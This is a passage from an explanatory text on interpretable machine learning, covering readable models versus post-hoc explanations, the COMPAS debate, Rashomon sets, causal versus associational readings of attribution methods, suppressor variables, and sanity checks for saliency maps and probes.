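An applicant who could read the lender's model wouldn't have to rely on a proxy that might differ from it. Rudin (2018) makes the best-known case for using such models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argues that if an explanation matched the model everywhere, it would be equivalent to the model, and the lender wouldn't need the original. Otherwise, the explanation is wrong in some cases. For example, one that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and the user can't tell which people those are.

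Even a proxy that reproduces nearly all of a model's predictions can misdescribe how the model reaches them. American courts use COMPAS, a proprietary score, to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, with race as one of its features, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that race correlates with age and criminal history in these data, and that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear. A linear proxy could therefore put weight on race even if COMPAS never used it. COMPAS's formula is secret, so it may still use race, but ProPublica's proxy could not establish whether it does.

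Rudin's dilemma, like Afroogh and colleagues' second paradox, applies only to proxies, because she defines an explanation as a separate model that is supposed to replicate most of the original's behaviour. She suggests calling methods that report trends in the predictions "summary statistics", which is close to Bordt and colleagues' view. She objects to making high-stakes decisions with a model that people can only summarise.

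She also has practical reasons. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge, so a judge has to combine that with the score somehow, and many judges may not know the score leaves it out. The score also requires more than 130 entries. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error.

### A scoring card and a set of curves

Rudin gives an example of a scoring system, a short list of items with whole-number points, that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested within three years. Two items give a point each for the number of prior arrests, starting at two. Another gives a point for an arrest under a local ordinance, and another for being 18 to 24 at release. Being 40 or older takes a point away. The total gives the risk:

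| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A 22-year-old with two prior arrests, neither under a local ordinance, scores 2, which means a risk of 73.1%. A 30-year-old with the same record would have a risk of 50%. A judge can check this in seconds and can see that the current charge does not affect the score.

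An algorithm called RiskSLIM produced the card from data. It searches for points between −10 and 10 that minimise

average prediction loss + λ × (number of items used)

where a larger λ gives a shorter card. Restricting the points to whole numbers makes the search very hard. One of Rudin's collaborators spent months trying to build such a card by hand before the algorithm helped him.

A generalised additive model (GAM) can represent more complicated patterns. It gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results:

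prediction = constant + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + …

The reader looks up the applicant's age on one curve and her income on another, then adds the two values. The pneumonia model that linked asthma to a lower risk of death worked this way, so its developers could see the problem.

In a GAM, a feature's partial dependence plot has the same shape as its curve, and everyone's ICE curves are parallel, so no effects can cancel out. But a GAM with only single-feature curves can't represent the lender's formula, 2·x1·x2 + x3. Its best approximation is x3, the same result as LIME with equal weights. Explainable boosting machines (EBMs), a popular kind of GAM that builds its curves from many small decision trees, can also include terms for pairs of features. One such term would be enough to capture the lender's formula exactly, but for each added pair the reader must study another table or heatmap.

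### Does readability cost accuracy?

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, at least for tables whose features mean something on their own. Her best-known example is a list of three rules that predicts an arrest within two years for

- men aged 18 to 20,
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and
- anyone with more than three prior offences.

On data from Broward County in Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS. This is good evidence that COMPAS is needlessly complicated, but a weak test of the general claim, because experts designed COMPAS without using a standard learning algorithm. A 2018 credit-scoring contest is a better test. The organisers asked for an opaque model plus an explanation, but an additive model won a prize, and Rudin reports no difference in performance between the two approaches.

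Larger comparisons gave additive models some support. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven additive models with seven common machine learning models on twenty data sets and argued against a strict trade-off. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. On 24 real data sets, EBMs averaged 0.9080, almost the same as XGBoost and slightly below LightGBM's 0.9094. XGBoost and LightGBM each combine many decision trees.

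The same paper questions whether EBMs should be called readable. The average EBM on the real data sets scored 2,278 on the paper's measure of complexity. A doctor can inspect any one curve but can hardly keep the whole model in mind. The paper's own, more compact models had AUCs 0.6 to 1.4 points lower on average.

The type of readable model matters too. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 readable methods on 216 data sets. When the target was a number, EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, did best, and linear models did worst. When the target was yes or no, most methods did about equally well, and a data set's properties gave little guidance on which to choose.

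Opaque models have since improved. *Interpretable Machine Learning: Fundamental Principles and 10 Grand Challenges* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reported that neural networks generally had no advantage on tabular data. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) found that tabular foundation models such as TabPFN excelled on small data sets. In November 2026, such models took the top places in the rankings that *TabAbax* (2026) reports for 98 classification data sets. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) describes TabPFN's internal processing as opaque.

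These rankings include a measure called improvability, which *TabPFN-3* (2026) defines for each data set as

(method's error − best method's error) / method's error

Average improvability was 9.7% for the leading foundation model, 20.8% for the tuned tree-based model CatBoost, and 32.2% for tuned linear models. If a linear model has an AUC of 0.900, and its error is counted as 0.100, an improvability of 32% means that the best method has an AUC of about 0.932. Tuned random forests averaged 28.1%, only slightly better than the linear models, so opacity alone doesn't make a model much more accurate.

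If EBMs only match tree-based models, then like those models they probably now trail the foundation models, though these results come from different data sets. One way to narrow the gap is to have a foundation model produce a readable model. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, which estimates all the curves of an additive model in a single pass.

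Rudin replies that people who understand a model can find and correct mistakes in the data, a benefit that rankings can't test because benchmarks keep the data fixed. When she helped to predict electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Interpreting the results and reprocessing the data led to much larger gains. This is a single project, but it resembles the pneumonia case.

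Any loss of accuracy from using a readable model therefore has to be measured for each problem. One of Rudin's policy proposals would require organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate readable ones are on the same task. This seems a sensible rule whichever kind of model turns out to be more accurate.

### Many good models

Rudin's explanation for why accurate readable models exist relies on the Rashomon set, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. It contains every model that predicts nearly as well as the best one:

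all models f with error(f) ≤ lowest error + ε

where ε is the loss of accuracy one will accept. A finite data set often can't distinguish between many such models. If the set is large and varied, Rudin argues, it probably includes a readable model. This is an argument about likelihood, and she presents it as a theory that still needs testing.

But a large Rashomon set can also contain several readable models that give different impressions of the same data. Consider four flats:

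| Rooms | Area (m²) | Price ($1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 300 |
| 3 | 70 | 550 |
| 4 | 80 | 600 |
| 5 | 110 | 850 |

Ordinary linear regression gives three models, depending on which features the analyst includes:

| Model of the price | Weight on rooms | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| 170·rooms − 20 | +170 | 94.8% |
| 7.8·area − 10 | none | 99.7% |
| 10·area − 50·rooms | −50 | 100% |

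If ε allows a loss of six percentage points, all three are in the Rashomon set. Adding area to the model changes the weight on rooms from +170 to −50. In these data, each extra room comes with 22 m² more space on average, which adds 220 to the price, and 220 − 50 = 170. The +170 is the price difference per extra room when size also varies, while the −50 is the difference between flats of the same size, where more rooms means smaller ones. Both weights are correct, but someone who saw only one of the formulas could easily conclude that rooms always raise the price, or always lower it.

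More data wouldn't necessarily settle which formula to use, and it couldn't for models A, B and C, which were also one-line formulas. Anyone can read these formulas directly, without relying on a proxy. Reading them shows what the model computes but doesn't settle what its weights mean.

Rudin considers this variety an advantage, because experts can choose the model that makes most sense to them without losing accuracy. She notes that Murdoch and colleagues do not share her view of instability. She also accepts that the weights in a purely predictive model do not show what causes the outcome. But experts may choose the formula that confirms what they already believed, as many practitioners did when they chose between conflicting explanations, and a company could choose the one that looks least objectionable. Publishing a few of the equally accurate alternatives would make both problems easier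 to spot.

### What people do with a readable model

A readable model only helps users if they can do something with what they read. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 online participants, and registered their hypotheses in advance. The task was to estimate the prices of flats in one New York neighbourhood with the help of a linear regression. One version used two features:

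price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Another model used eight features, and both explained 82% of the variance in prices. Some participants saw the formula, while others saw the model as a black box. With one exception, the researchers chose flats for which both models gave the same rounded price, so that only the presentation differed. The eight-feature model gave the total number of rooms a negative weight, because that number correlates with the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms, and the researchers worried that the negative weight might look like a mistake.

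In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten flats and then judged twelve more. For each flat, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. A control group had no model. People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing the model's predictions. But on ordinary flats they followed those predictions no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box did, although following them more closely would have made their estimates more accurate.

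The last two flats tested whether people would catch the model's mistakes. The researchers invented one of them, with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, so it valued this flat at about $1.5 million, far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who could not. The other was a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which the two-feature model overpriced by $541,000. For this flat, the groups did not differ significantly in how far they departed from the model's price.

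A second experiment, with 750 people and prices divided by ten, gave much the same results. In the third, 1,000 people priced all the flats before learning there was a model, and could then revise their estimates. Seeing the formula no longer made them worse at correcting mistakes. The researchers suspected that the numbers in the formula had distracted people from the flat's odd layout in the earlier experiments.

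They tested this idea on another 800 people, warning some of them that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people shown the formula corrected the model less than people shown the black box, as before. With the warning, the two groups did not differ significantly. This supports the idea of information overload. Such a warning would also be easy to add to a real system.

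The participants were lay people using one kind of model for one task, so judges or doctors might do better. Still, the results give reason to doubt that users will notice a readable model's mistakes. The formula did help the researchers. They saw its large weight on bathrooms and could then invent flats whose prices the model would get wrong. An auditor with time to study a formula can do the same, but someone working through many cases in a row may not manage it.

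Rudin, Chen and colleagues write that readable models "permit a decision of trust" and may lead people to distrust a model. These results don't contradict that fairly modest claim about trust. The experiments show that people who can see a model's formula don't always make that decision well, and lay users can misread explanations of readable models too.

### Where no readable model is known

Readable models are harder to define for pictures, because a rule about a few pixels would not mean much to a person. Rudin describes neural networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training pictures, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow. The comparisons determine the prediction, so they are not a post-hoc explanation. These networks were about as accurate as the ones they were built from. A viewer can see which parts the network matched, but not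 everything that made it score them as similar.

Rudin and Wortman Vaughan, who worked on the pricing experiments, signed the 2026 position paper by Moshkovitz and colleagues. The group prefers readable models "when feasible", but accepts that large language models and many other modern systems have no known readable form, so post-hoc methods are often the only tools available. In 2018 Rudin suggested banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs equally well. Such a ban could force a lender to replace its credit model, but it would rarely affect large language models, because they usually have no readable alternative.

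## When does a description of a model say something about the world?

Courts, lenders and regulators want to understand a model because it affects decisions. Scientists often study a model only to learn about what it predicts. Allen, Gan and Zheng (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery*, list genetic markers of disease and the laws of physical systems among the discoveries that researchers have made this way. They add that a post-hoc description leads to a true discovery only if the model and the description both capture how the data arose.

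Studying a model to learn about the world is scientific inference, as opposed to model audit. A scientist has to rely on the model because she has no outside standard to judge it by. Freiesleben and colleagues advise her to draw conclusions about the world only after several rounds of auditing and improving the model.

### Reading the whole model instead of its parts

In Newton's law of gravity, every symbol stands for something:

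F = G × m1 × m2 / r²

F is the force between two bodies, m1 and m2 are their masses, r is the distance between them, and G is the strength of gravity. Freiesleben and colleagues call such a model elementwise representational. Scientists build these models by hand from what they already know, and if part of one has no meaning, they try to interpret it or remove it. Laura, the researcher in the school example, also fitted a model of this kind. It was a straight line whose slope stands for how strongly maths grades are associated with Portuguese grades.

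Her neural network was more accurate, but none of its weights represents anything about pupils. Some training techniques work against such a correspondence. Dropout, for example, switches off random parts of a network during training so that the network doesn't depend on any single part. Traditional models differ only in degree, since physicists still argue about what the wave function represents.

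Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that only the network as a whole represents something, and that scientists should describe its overall behaviour instead of interpreting its parts. What the whole represents depends on how the developers measured error during training. Suppose three pupils with identical records got 4, 11 and 12 in maths. The single prediction that minimises squared error is their mean, 9, and the one that minimises absolute error is their median, 11. A network trained on squared error therefore approximates the mean outcome for each combination of features, and one trained on absolute error approximates the median.

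### What counts as a property descriptor

A descriptor, as defined earlier, can summarise any property of a model. A property descriptor has to meet a stricter definition. Let m be the best possible predictor for the chosen measure of error, and let Q be the true answer to a question about the world. A function g that takes in a model and returns a description is a property descriptor for that question if

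- g(m) = Q, so that applying it to the best predictor gives the right answer, and
- g is continuous, so that applying it to a model close to the best predictor gives an answer close to the right one.

The function may also use knowledge about which features occur together.

Under the second condition, two models are close if they make similar predictions, on average, for inputs as they occur in the population. Models A, B and C, the three formulas for two features that are always equal, make identical predictions for everyone, so the distance between them is zero and a continuous function has to give all three the same description. The partial dependence plot (PDP) for x1 does not, because its slope is 1 for model A, 0.5 for model B and 3 for model C. Permutation feature importance (PFI) and marginal SHAP values also differ between the three models, so none of these methods is a property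 descriptor for such data. An auditor still needs them to find out what the models would do with a mistyped entry that makes the two features unequal.

### The five steps in the school example

Freiesleben and colleagues propose five steps for getting from a question about the world to an answer with a stated uncertainty.

Laura starts by turning her question into a formula. She wants to know how language skills relate to maths skills, and she settles for the average maths grade among pupils with a given Portuguese grade p:

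Q(p) = E[maths | Portuguese = p]

where E stands for an average over the population.

Next she checks whether the best predictor could answer this question at all. Trained on squared error with all the features, it would give the average maths grade for every complete combination of features, which is more specific than she needs. But an average of group averages, weighted by the size of the groups, equals the overall average. If 60% of the pupils with a 12 in Portuguese belong to a group that averages 13 in maths, and the rest average 8, then pupils with a 12 average 0.6 × 13 + 0.4 × 8 = 11. In general,

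Q(p) = E[m(all features) | Portuguese = p]

so the best predictor can answer her question if she also knows how the other features are distributed among pupils with each Portuguese grade.

The third step replaces the best predictor m in this formula with her network. The result is the conditional partial dependence plot (cPDP), sometimes called an M-plot. An ordinary PDP for a grade of 18 sets the grade to 18 for every pupil, including those whose other features make that grade very unlikely. The cPDP averages only over pupils who could plausibly have an 18. For models A, B and C it gives the same values, −1 and 1.

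In the fourth step Laura estimates this curve from the maths data set, which has 395 pupils, few of them with very low or very high Portuguese grades. She therefore adds six copies of the data with the Portuguese grade moved up or down by one, two or three points, reasoning that pupils' performance varies from day to day and teachers mark inconsistently. Then she averages the network's predictions at each grade. A different assumption about how noisy school grades are would give a somewhat different curve.

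The last step is to quantify the uncertainty, which has two sources. Model error is the difference between the curve for her network and the curve for the best predictor. Estimation error is the difference between the curve she computed from her sample and the one the same network would give with unlimited data. As with an ordinary PDP, recomputing the curve with other samples shows only the estimation error. To capture the model error, she also has to retrain the network.

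Her curve rises steeply between Portuguese grades of about 8 and 17 and looks flatter outside that range. The 95% confidence band is narrow within the range, and most of its width there comes from model error. Outside the range, the band is so wide that she can't tell whether the relationship really flattens. More data on pupils with such grades might settle this.

Even the narrow part of the band depends on an assumption that she can't test. The expected squared model error has two components:

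expected squared model error = bias² + variance

Retraining shows the variance, or how much the curve changes from one training set to the next, but not the bias, or how far the average of these curves is from the truth. Freiesleben and colleagues have to assume that the bias is zero, meaning that the learning algorithm finds the best predictor on average. An algorithm that always smoothed away a real bend would produce similar curves every time, and the narrow band around them would be in the wrong place. The researchers also warn that reusing the same pupils for retraining can make the variance look smaller than it is.

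The interval of 0.63 to 0.91 for the linear model's slope also requires an assumption, and a more restrictive one, because it is valid only if the relationship is a straight line. Laura can drop that assumption by using the network.

She hardly needed a network for this question, however, because she could have averaged the recorded maths grades of pupils with each Portuguese grade. Freiesleben and colleagues advise against using machine learning where other means are more reliable. They recommend it when the features are easy to collect but the outcome is expensive to measure or lies in the future. For example, if she had the features of 10,000 pupils but the maths grades of only 395, the network could predict the missing grades.

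Their approach also covers questions that simple averages can't easily answer. In terms of the school example, they match questions with methods as follows:

| Question | Method |
|---|---|
| What maths grade should we expect if we know only the Portuguese grade? | conditional PDP |
| How much worse would predictions be without the Portuguese grade? | conditional PFI |
| What is the Portuguese grade's fair share of the model's accuracy? | SAGE |
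| How does the expected maths grade vary with the Portuguese grade among pupils who otherwise resemble this one? | ICE curve, where such pupils exist |
| What is the Portuguese grade's fair share of this pupil's prediction? | conditional SHAP values |
| Under what realistic conditions, similar to this pupil's, would we expect a given maths grade? | counterfactuals limited to realistic inputs |

Every method in the table is either a conditional version of a standard one or is restricted to realistic inputs. Many do not yet have a measure of uncertainty. The approach is also hard to apply to images, because scientists ask about objects while the model's features are pixels.

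### Which importance scores show an association

Scientists often want to know only whether a feature is related to the outcome. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann et al., 2024) shows that this can mean several things. A doctor with measurements of many biomarkers may want to know which of them are associated with a disease, so that each would help to predict it on its own. She may want to know which ones she has to keep measuring because they add information that all the others lack. Or she may want to know whether a particular set of cheap tests could replace an expensive one.

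Whether a feature is useful can depend on which other features are already known. A noisy copy of a good biomarker is associated with the disease but adds nothing once the original is known. In the lender's data, where the outcome was 2·x1·x2 + x3, x1 has no association with the outcome on its own, because the outcome has the same distribution whether x1 is 1 or −1. Once x2 and x3 are known, however, x1 determines the outcome. Ewald and colleagues conclude that no importance score can answer more than one of the doctor's questions.

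Ordinary PFI is a poor guide to any of them. Ewald and colleagues prove that a score above zero shows an association if the features are independent among cases with the same outcome, which is rarely realistic. Otherwise, a feature unrelated to the outcome can get a high score. They simulated 10,000 observations in which x1 and x2 were almost identical and both unrelated to the outcome. A linear regression with interactions explained more than 99% of the variance, but it included the term 0.36·x1 − 0.36·x2. This term was practically zero for every unshuffled observation, so it barely affected the predictions. Shuffling either feature broke the match between them, and PFI rated both as relevant.

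Two methods that retrain the model avoid this problem. LOCI (leave one covariate in) trains a model on a single feature and measures how much better it predicts than always guessing the average outcome. LOCO (leave one covariate out) retrains the model without the feature and measures how much worse it predicts. If the models are close to the best possible, a LOCI score above zero shows that the feature is associated with the outcome on its own, and a LOCO score above zero shows that it improves prediction even when all the other features are known. In the simulation, LOCI identified exactly the three features associated with the outcome.

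Ewald and colleagues also discuss a data scientist who has 731 days of bicycle rental records and a random forest that explains 90% of the variance. PFI and LOCO rank the features differently, and she doesn't know which ranking to believe. The LOCO scores for temperature and season support the claim that each adds information the other features lack. The PFI scores don't support such claims, because a feature could score high merely by sharing information with others.

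A score of zero proves less than a positive one. Suppose a drug makes blood pressure vary much more between patients but leaves the average unchanged. A model trained on squared error predicts averages, so knowing who took the drug doesn't improve its predictions. Every one of these scores will be zero, even though the drug affects blood pressure.

### From association to cause

Even a perfect answer to Laura's question would describe only an association. She may want to know whether tutoring in Portuguese would improve pupils' maths, or whether a particular pupil who isn't a native speaker would have done better with tutoring as a child. The computer scientist Judea Pearl places such questions on a ladder, with association on the lowest rung, the effects of interventions on the second, and what would have happened to an individual on the third. Freiesleben and colleagues note that supervised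 learning is limited to the lowest rung, and that descriptions of the models it produces generally are too.

An invented example shows how far apart the first two rungs can be. Suppose half the pupils get support at home, which helps with both subjects, and the average maths grades are as follows:

| | Support at home | No support |
|---|---|---|
| Good language skills | 14 | 10 |
| Poor language skills | 12 | 8 |

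Pupils with good language skills score 2 points higher in maths in both columns. But 80% of supported pupils have good language skills, compared with 20% of the others. Pupils with good language skills therefore average 0.8 × 14 + 0.2 × 10 = 13.2, and those with poor skills average 0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 8 = 8.8, so the cPDP for a perfect model rises by 4.4. This is the right answer to Laura's original question, but most of the difference comes from support at home.

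The ordinary PDP enters good language skills for everyone, half of whom have support, and gets 12. With poor skills it gets 10, so it rises by only 2. If support at home is the only common cause of the two skills, and maths skills don't affect language skills, then 2 points is also what a pupil would gain on average from better language skills. The two plots weight the groups differently:

- cPDP: Σ (share of group c among pupils with language level x) × (average maths grade for x and c)
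- PDP: Σ (share of group c among all pupils) × (average maths grade for x and c)

Statisticians call the second expression the adjustment formula. It gives the feature's causal effect on the outcome if the other features in the model satisfy Pearl's backdoor criterion: they must account for every common cause of the feature and the outcome, and none can be a consequence of the feature. A method can therefore be suitable for estimating causal effects even if it describes associations incorrectly.

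The plot doesn't show whether the criterion holds. If the school had no record of support at home, the model would use only language skills, and both plots would rise by 4.4. Adding more features can introduce another error. If better language skills help pupils in maths partly by helping them follow lessons, adding a test of how well they follow lessons will hide part of the effect. The researcher therefore needs to know something about causes before choosing the features.

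Freiesleben and colleagues mention other routes to a causal conclusion. If the features have no causal connections with one another and all of them cause the outcome, a causal reading of the model also holds for the world. Researchers can also train on experimental data and look for a model that stays accurate when someone intervenes. Even a correct causal diagram combined with observational data isn't enough to determine what would have happened to an individual under different conditions.

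Many papers that discuss causality in this field mean only the effect of a model's inputs on its predictions. Janzing and colleagues, for example, defended marginal SHAP values by comparing them to an experiment on the model. Changing an input can change the prediction even when changing the corresponding thing in the world has no effect on the outcome. Sarpong and Commey observe that the assumptions needed to turn an attribution into a causal finding are rarely stated and even more rarely satisfied. These assumptions failed for the asthma pattern in the pneumonia model, because the model had no feature for how aggressively the hospital treated each patient.

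### A feature that helps but has no link to the target

A feature can be important to a model even if it has no association with the outcome. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, describe a disease marker whose normal level differs between the sexes, although the disease is equally common in both. In a simple numerical version, the target Z is 1 for sick people and −1 for healthy ones, and the marker's normal level D is 1 for men and −1 for women. The laboratory measures the marker as x1 = Z + D, and the patient's record gives sex as x2 = D.

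| | Z | x1 | x2 | x1 − x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick man | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Sick woman | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Healthy man | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Healthy woman | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

If the four kinds of people are equally common, sex alone is useless for predicting the disease. The measurement alone can't distinguish sick women from healthy men, since both have a reading of 0. The formula x1 − x2 subtracts the baseline and predicts the disease correctly every time. Statisticians call a feature like x2 a suppressor, because the model uses it to suppress noise in another feature.

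Once the measurement is known, sex becomes informative about disease, because among people with a reading of 0, all the women are sick and all the men are healthy. Statisticians call the measurement x1 a collider because sex (Z) and disease (D) both affect it. Two unrelated causes of a collider become associated among people who share the same collider value. *cc-Shapley* (2026) defines suppressors in terms of this effect.

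The main descriptions of the formula treat the two features as follows:

| Description | x1 (measurement) | x2 (sex) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight, also the gradient | 1 | −1 |
| PDP over the feature's range | rises by 4 | falls by 2 |
| PFI, squared error | 4 | 2 |
| Marginal SHAP values for a sick woman | 0 | 1 |
| Conditional SHAP values for a sick woman | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| cPDP over the feature's range | rises by 2 | flat |
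| Covariance with the prediction | 1 | 0 |

Marginal SHAP attributes the sick woman's diagnosis entirely to her sex, because her measurement of 0 is exactly average. A counterfactual explanation could be that the model would have classified her as healthy if her record had listed her as a man. Both descriptions of the model are correct, but a doctor who saw them could easily conclude that women are more prone to the disease.

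Making the model simpler wouldn't help, since x1 − x2 is about as simple as a formula can be. Comparing several accurate models, a check that Allen and colleagues suggest for discoveries, wouldn't help either. Any model that predicts perfectly from these two features has to use sex, so the finding would look very stable.

### How often methods credit suppressors

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) works out what each method does in a more general version of the example. The noise in the two features has a correlation of c and standard deviations of s1 and s2. The best linear model gives the suppressor a weight of −c·s1/s2 for each unit of weight on the informative feature. With c = 0.8 and s1 three times s2, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times the informative feature's in absolute value. Looking only at the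 features with the largest weights would therefore make matters worse, because the suppressor ranks above the informative feature.

They prove that the gradient, PFI, PDPs, LIME, Integrated Gradients, counterfactuals and both versions of SHAP all give the suppressor some importance whenever c is not zero. A few methods give it exactly zero, including the cPDP and Pattern, which takes the covariance between each feature and the model's output, as in the last row of the table. These methods use the correlations in the data, but conditional SHAP does too and still gives the suppressor some importance.

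Wilming and colleagues (2021) tested explanation methods on artificial images of 8 by 8 pixels. The class of an image affected patches in the upper left and lower left, while a distractor unrelated to the class affected the upper left and upper right. They generated 100 data sets of 1,000 images, trained linear classifiers, and scored how well each method ranked class-related pixels above the others, with 0.5 meaning chance and 1 a perfect ranking. Even when the classifiers were almost always right, LIME and PFI stayed at about 0.6, SHAP did moderately well, and Pattern came close to 1. PFI gave the upper right corner, which contained only the distractor, much more importance than the lower left, which contained only the signal.

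This benchmark counts a pixel as important only if it is associated with the class. Pattern estimates exactly that association in linear data like these, so its near-perfect score was expected. Stefan Haufe, who co-wrote both Wilming papers, had also co-developed Pattern. The other methods' low scores are more informative, because they show that someone who uses a heatmap to find where the classes differ will often be wrong, even when the model is simple and accurate.

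Common tests of faithfulness don't reveal the problem. Removing sex from x1 − x2 makes the model worse, so a method that ranks sex highly passes these tests. Haufe and colleagues object that such tests fail to detect the same problem as the methods they are supposed to check.

### The reply that the credit is correct

Defenders of these methods can reply that the model does use x2, so a description of the model should report it. Chen and colleagues distinguish explanations that are true to the model from those that are true to the data, and consider the first better for most applications of explainable AI. If sex had a score of zero, an auditor would not see that errors in recording it could make the diagnoses wrong. Haufe and colleagues accept that most attribution methods aim to identify the features a model uses, but they object that people want these methods for debugging, discovery and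 advice, which also require knowing why the model uses a feature.

Even an audit can go wrong without that knowledge. Suppose a regulator sees the weight on sex and orders the hospital to remove it. The best prediction from the measurement alone is x1/2, which averages 0.5 for men and −0.5 for women. The original model gave both sexes the same average prediction, in line with the true rates of disease. The order would make the model less accurate and introduce a difference between the sexes in average prediction. *Feature salience* (2026) similarly argues that image classifiers that use a watermark only to cancel noise don't need correcting, and that correcting them may lower their performance.

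The credit is also correct about the data in one sense, because sex does add information once the measurement is known. LOCO would rightly give sex a score above zero. The mistake is to conclude that sex and the disease are associated in the population as a whole.

Haufe and colleagues want researchers to settle such matters with formal definitions of what makes an explanation correct. As a start they propose the statistical association property, which a method has if

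feature j gets a non-zero importance → feature j is associated with the target

They regard this as necessary, though not sufficient, for most of the purposes people have in mind. It would stop the doctor from blaming the patient's sex.

But the condition also excludes too much. In the lender's data, neither x1 nor x2 is associated with the outcome on its own, so a method that meets the condition would have to give both zero, although together they decide every application. A geneticist using such a method would miss genes that matter only in combination. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues left interactions for later work. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) tries to reduce the credit that suppressors get in more complex models.

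*cc-Shapley* also finds importance scores based on single features insufficient, and proposes taking causes into account. The two examples show why scores alone are not enough. The lender's x1 and the patient's sex both have a LOCI score of zero and a LOCO score above zero, so nobody can tell from the scores that x1 helps produce the lender's outcome while sex affects only the measurement.

Haufe and colleagues do not expect one definition to serve everybody. A regulator may ask whether a protected attribute unduly affects decisions, a doctor may ask whether a model relies on features with no biological relevance, and a developer may ask which features she can delete. Haufe and colleagues want researchers to collect such questions first, state each one formally, and only then design a method and test it on data where the right answer is known. Freiesleben and colleagues also start from the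 question, but they consider only questions that the best predictor could answer.

Stating a question formally can also show that the available data can't answer it. Haufe and colleagues cite work by Amir-Hossein Karimi and others, who defined recourse as the smallest set of actions in the world that would change a decision. Karimi's group proved that finding this set generally requires complete knowledge of how the features cause one another, which observational data alone can't provide. They then developed methods that need only part of this knowledge.

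## Do methods that look inside neural networks have the same limits?

A developer can record any number in a neural network's calculation, overwrite it and run the rest again. This makes it easy to change one cause at a time and watch what happens, which medical researchers can seldom do with a disease. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to use this access to work out how a network produces its outputs.

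Researchers who can look inside a neural network still need short descriptions of what they find, because the network produces so many numbers. Gemma 2 2B, one of Google's small language models, has 26 layers, and each layer passes on 2,304 numbers for every token (a word or part of a word). That makes about 60,000 numbers per token.

### Explanations of untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. An analyst who tests 50 useless features without that correction will usually find a "significant" one for the same reason. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the name "dead salmon" for explanations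 that a method produces for a network with nothing in it to explain.

Saliency maps, an early example, colour each pixel of a picture by how much it matters to the network's output, for instance by the size of the gradient. If the coloured pixels trace the outline of a bird, viewers tend to conclude that the network recognised the bird by its shape. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced networks' weights with random ones and found that saliency maps could still look plausible. A network with random weights has learned nothing about birds, so the outline must come from the picture or from the method, just as a program that only marks edges would produce the outline of a bird.

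Some saliency maps may still be useful, but this gave researchers a simple test. If a description hardly changes when the network's weights are randomized, it does not describe what the network learned.

Probes need the same test. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's internal activity. To look for sentiment in a language model, they feed it film reviews, record the activity h1, h2 and so on at one layer, and fit weights so that

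w1·h1 + w2·h2 + … + b > 0

for positive reviews and not for negative ones. If the probe works on new reviews, a simple formula can read the sentiment from that layer. People often add that the network has worked out the sentiment, or that it uses the sentiment to produce its output. The probe shows neither.

Even a random network can pass, because it gives different words different numbers and the probe learns from the labelled reviews which words are positive. Suppose the network represents "great" as (0.3, −1.2) and "awful" as (−0.7, 0.4). These numbers are arbitrary, but subtracting the second number from the first gives 1.5 for "great" and −1.1 for "awful", so a probe can use the difference to tell the words apart.

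*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports this experiment with the language model BERT and 1,000 film reviews. Probes on every layer of the trained model beat random guessing by a wide margin. The researchers then trained the same probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights and calculated

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random copies)

If none of the 100 copies matches the trained model, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. No layer of the trained model did significantly better than the random copies, although the later layers showed an upward trend. BERT may still represent sentiment in some richer way. A probe that averages over all the words in a review can do well just by detecting words like "awful", so a trained model has little room to outperform the random copies on this task.

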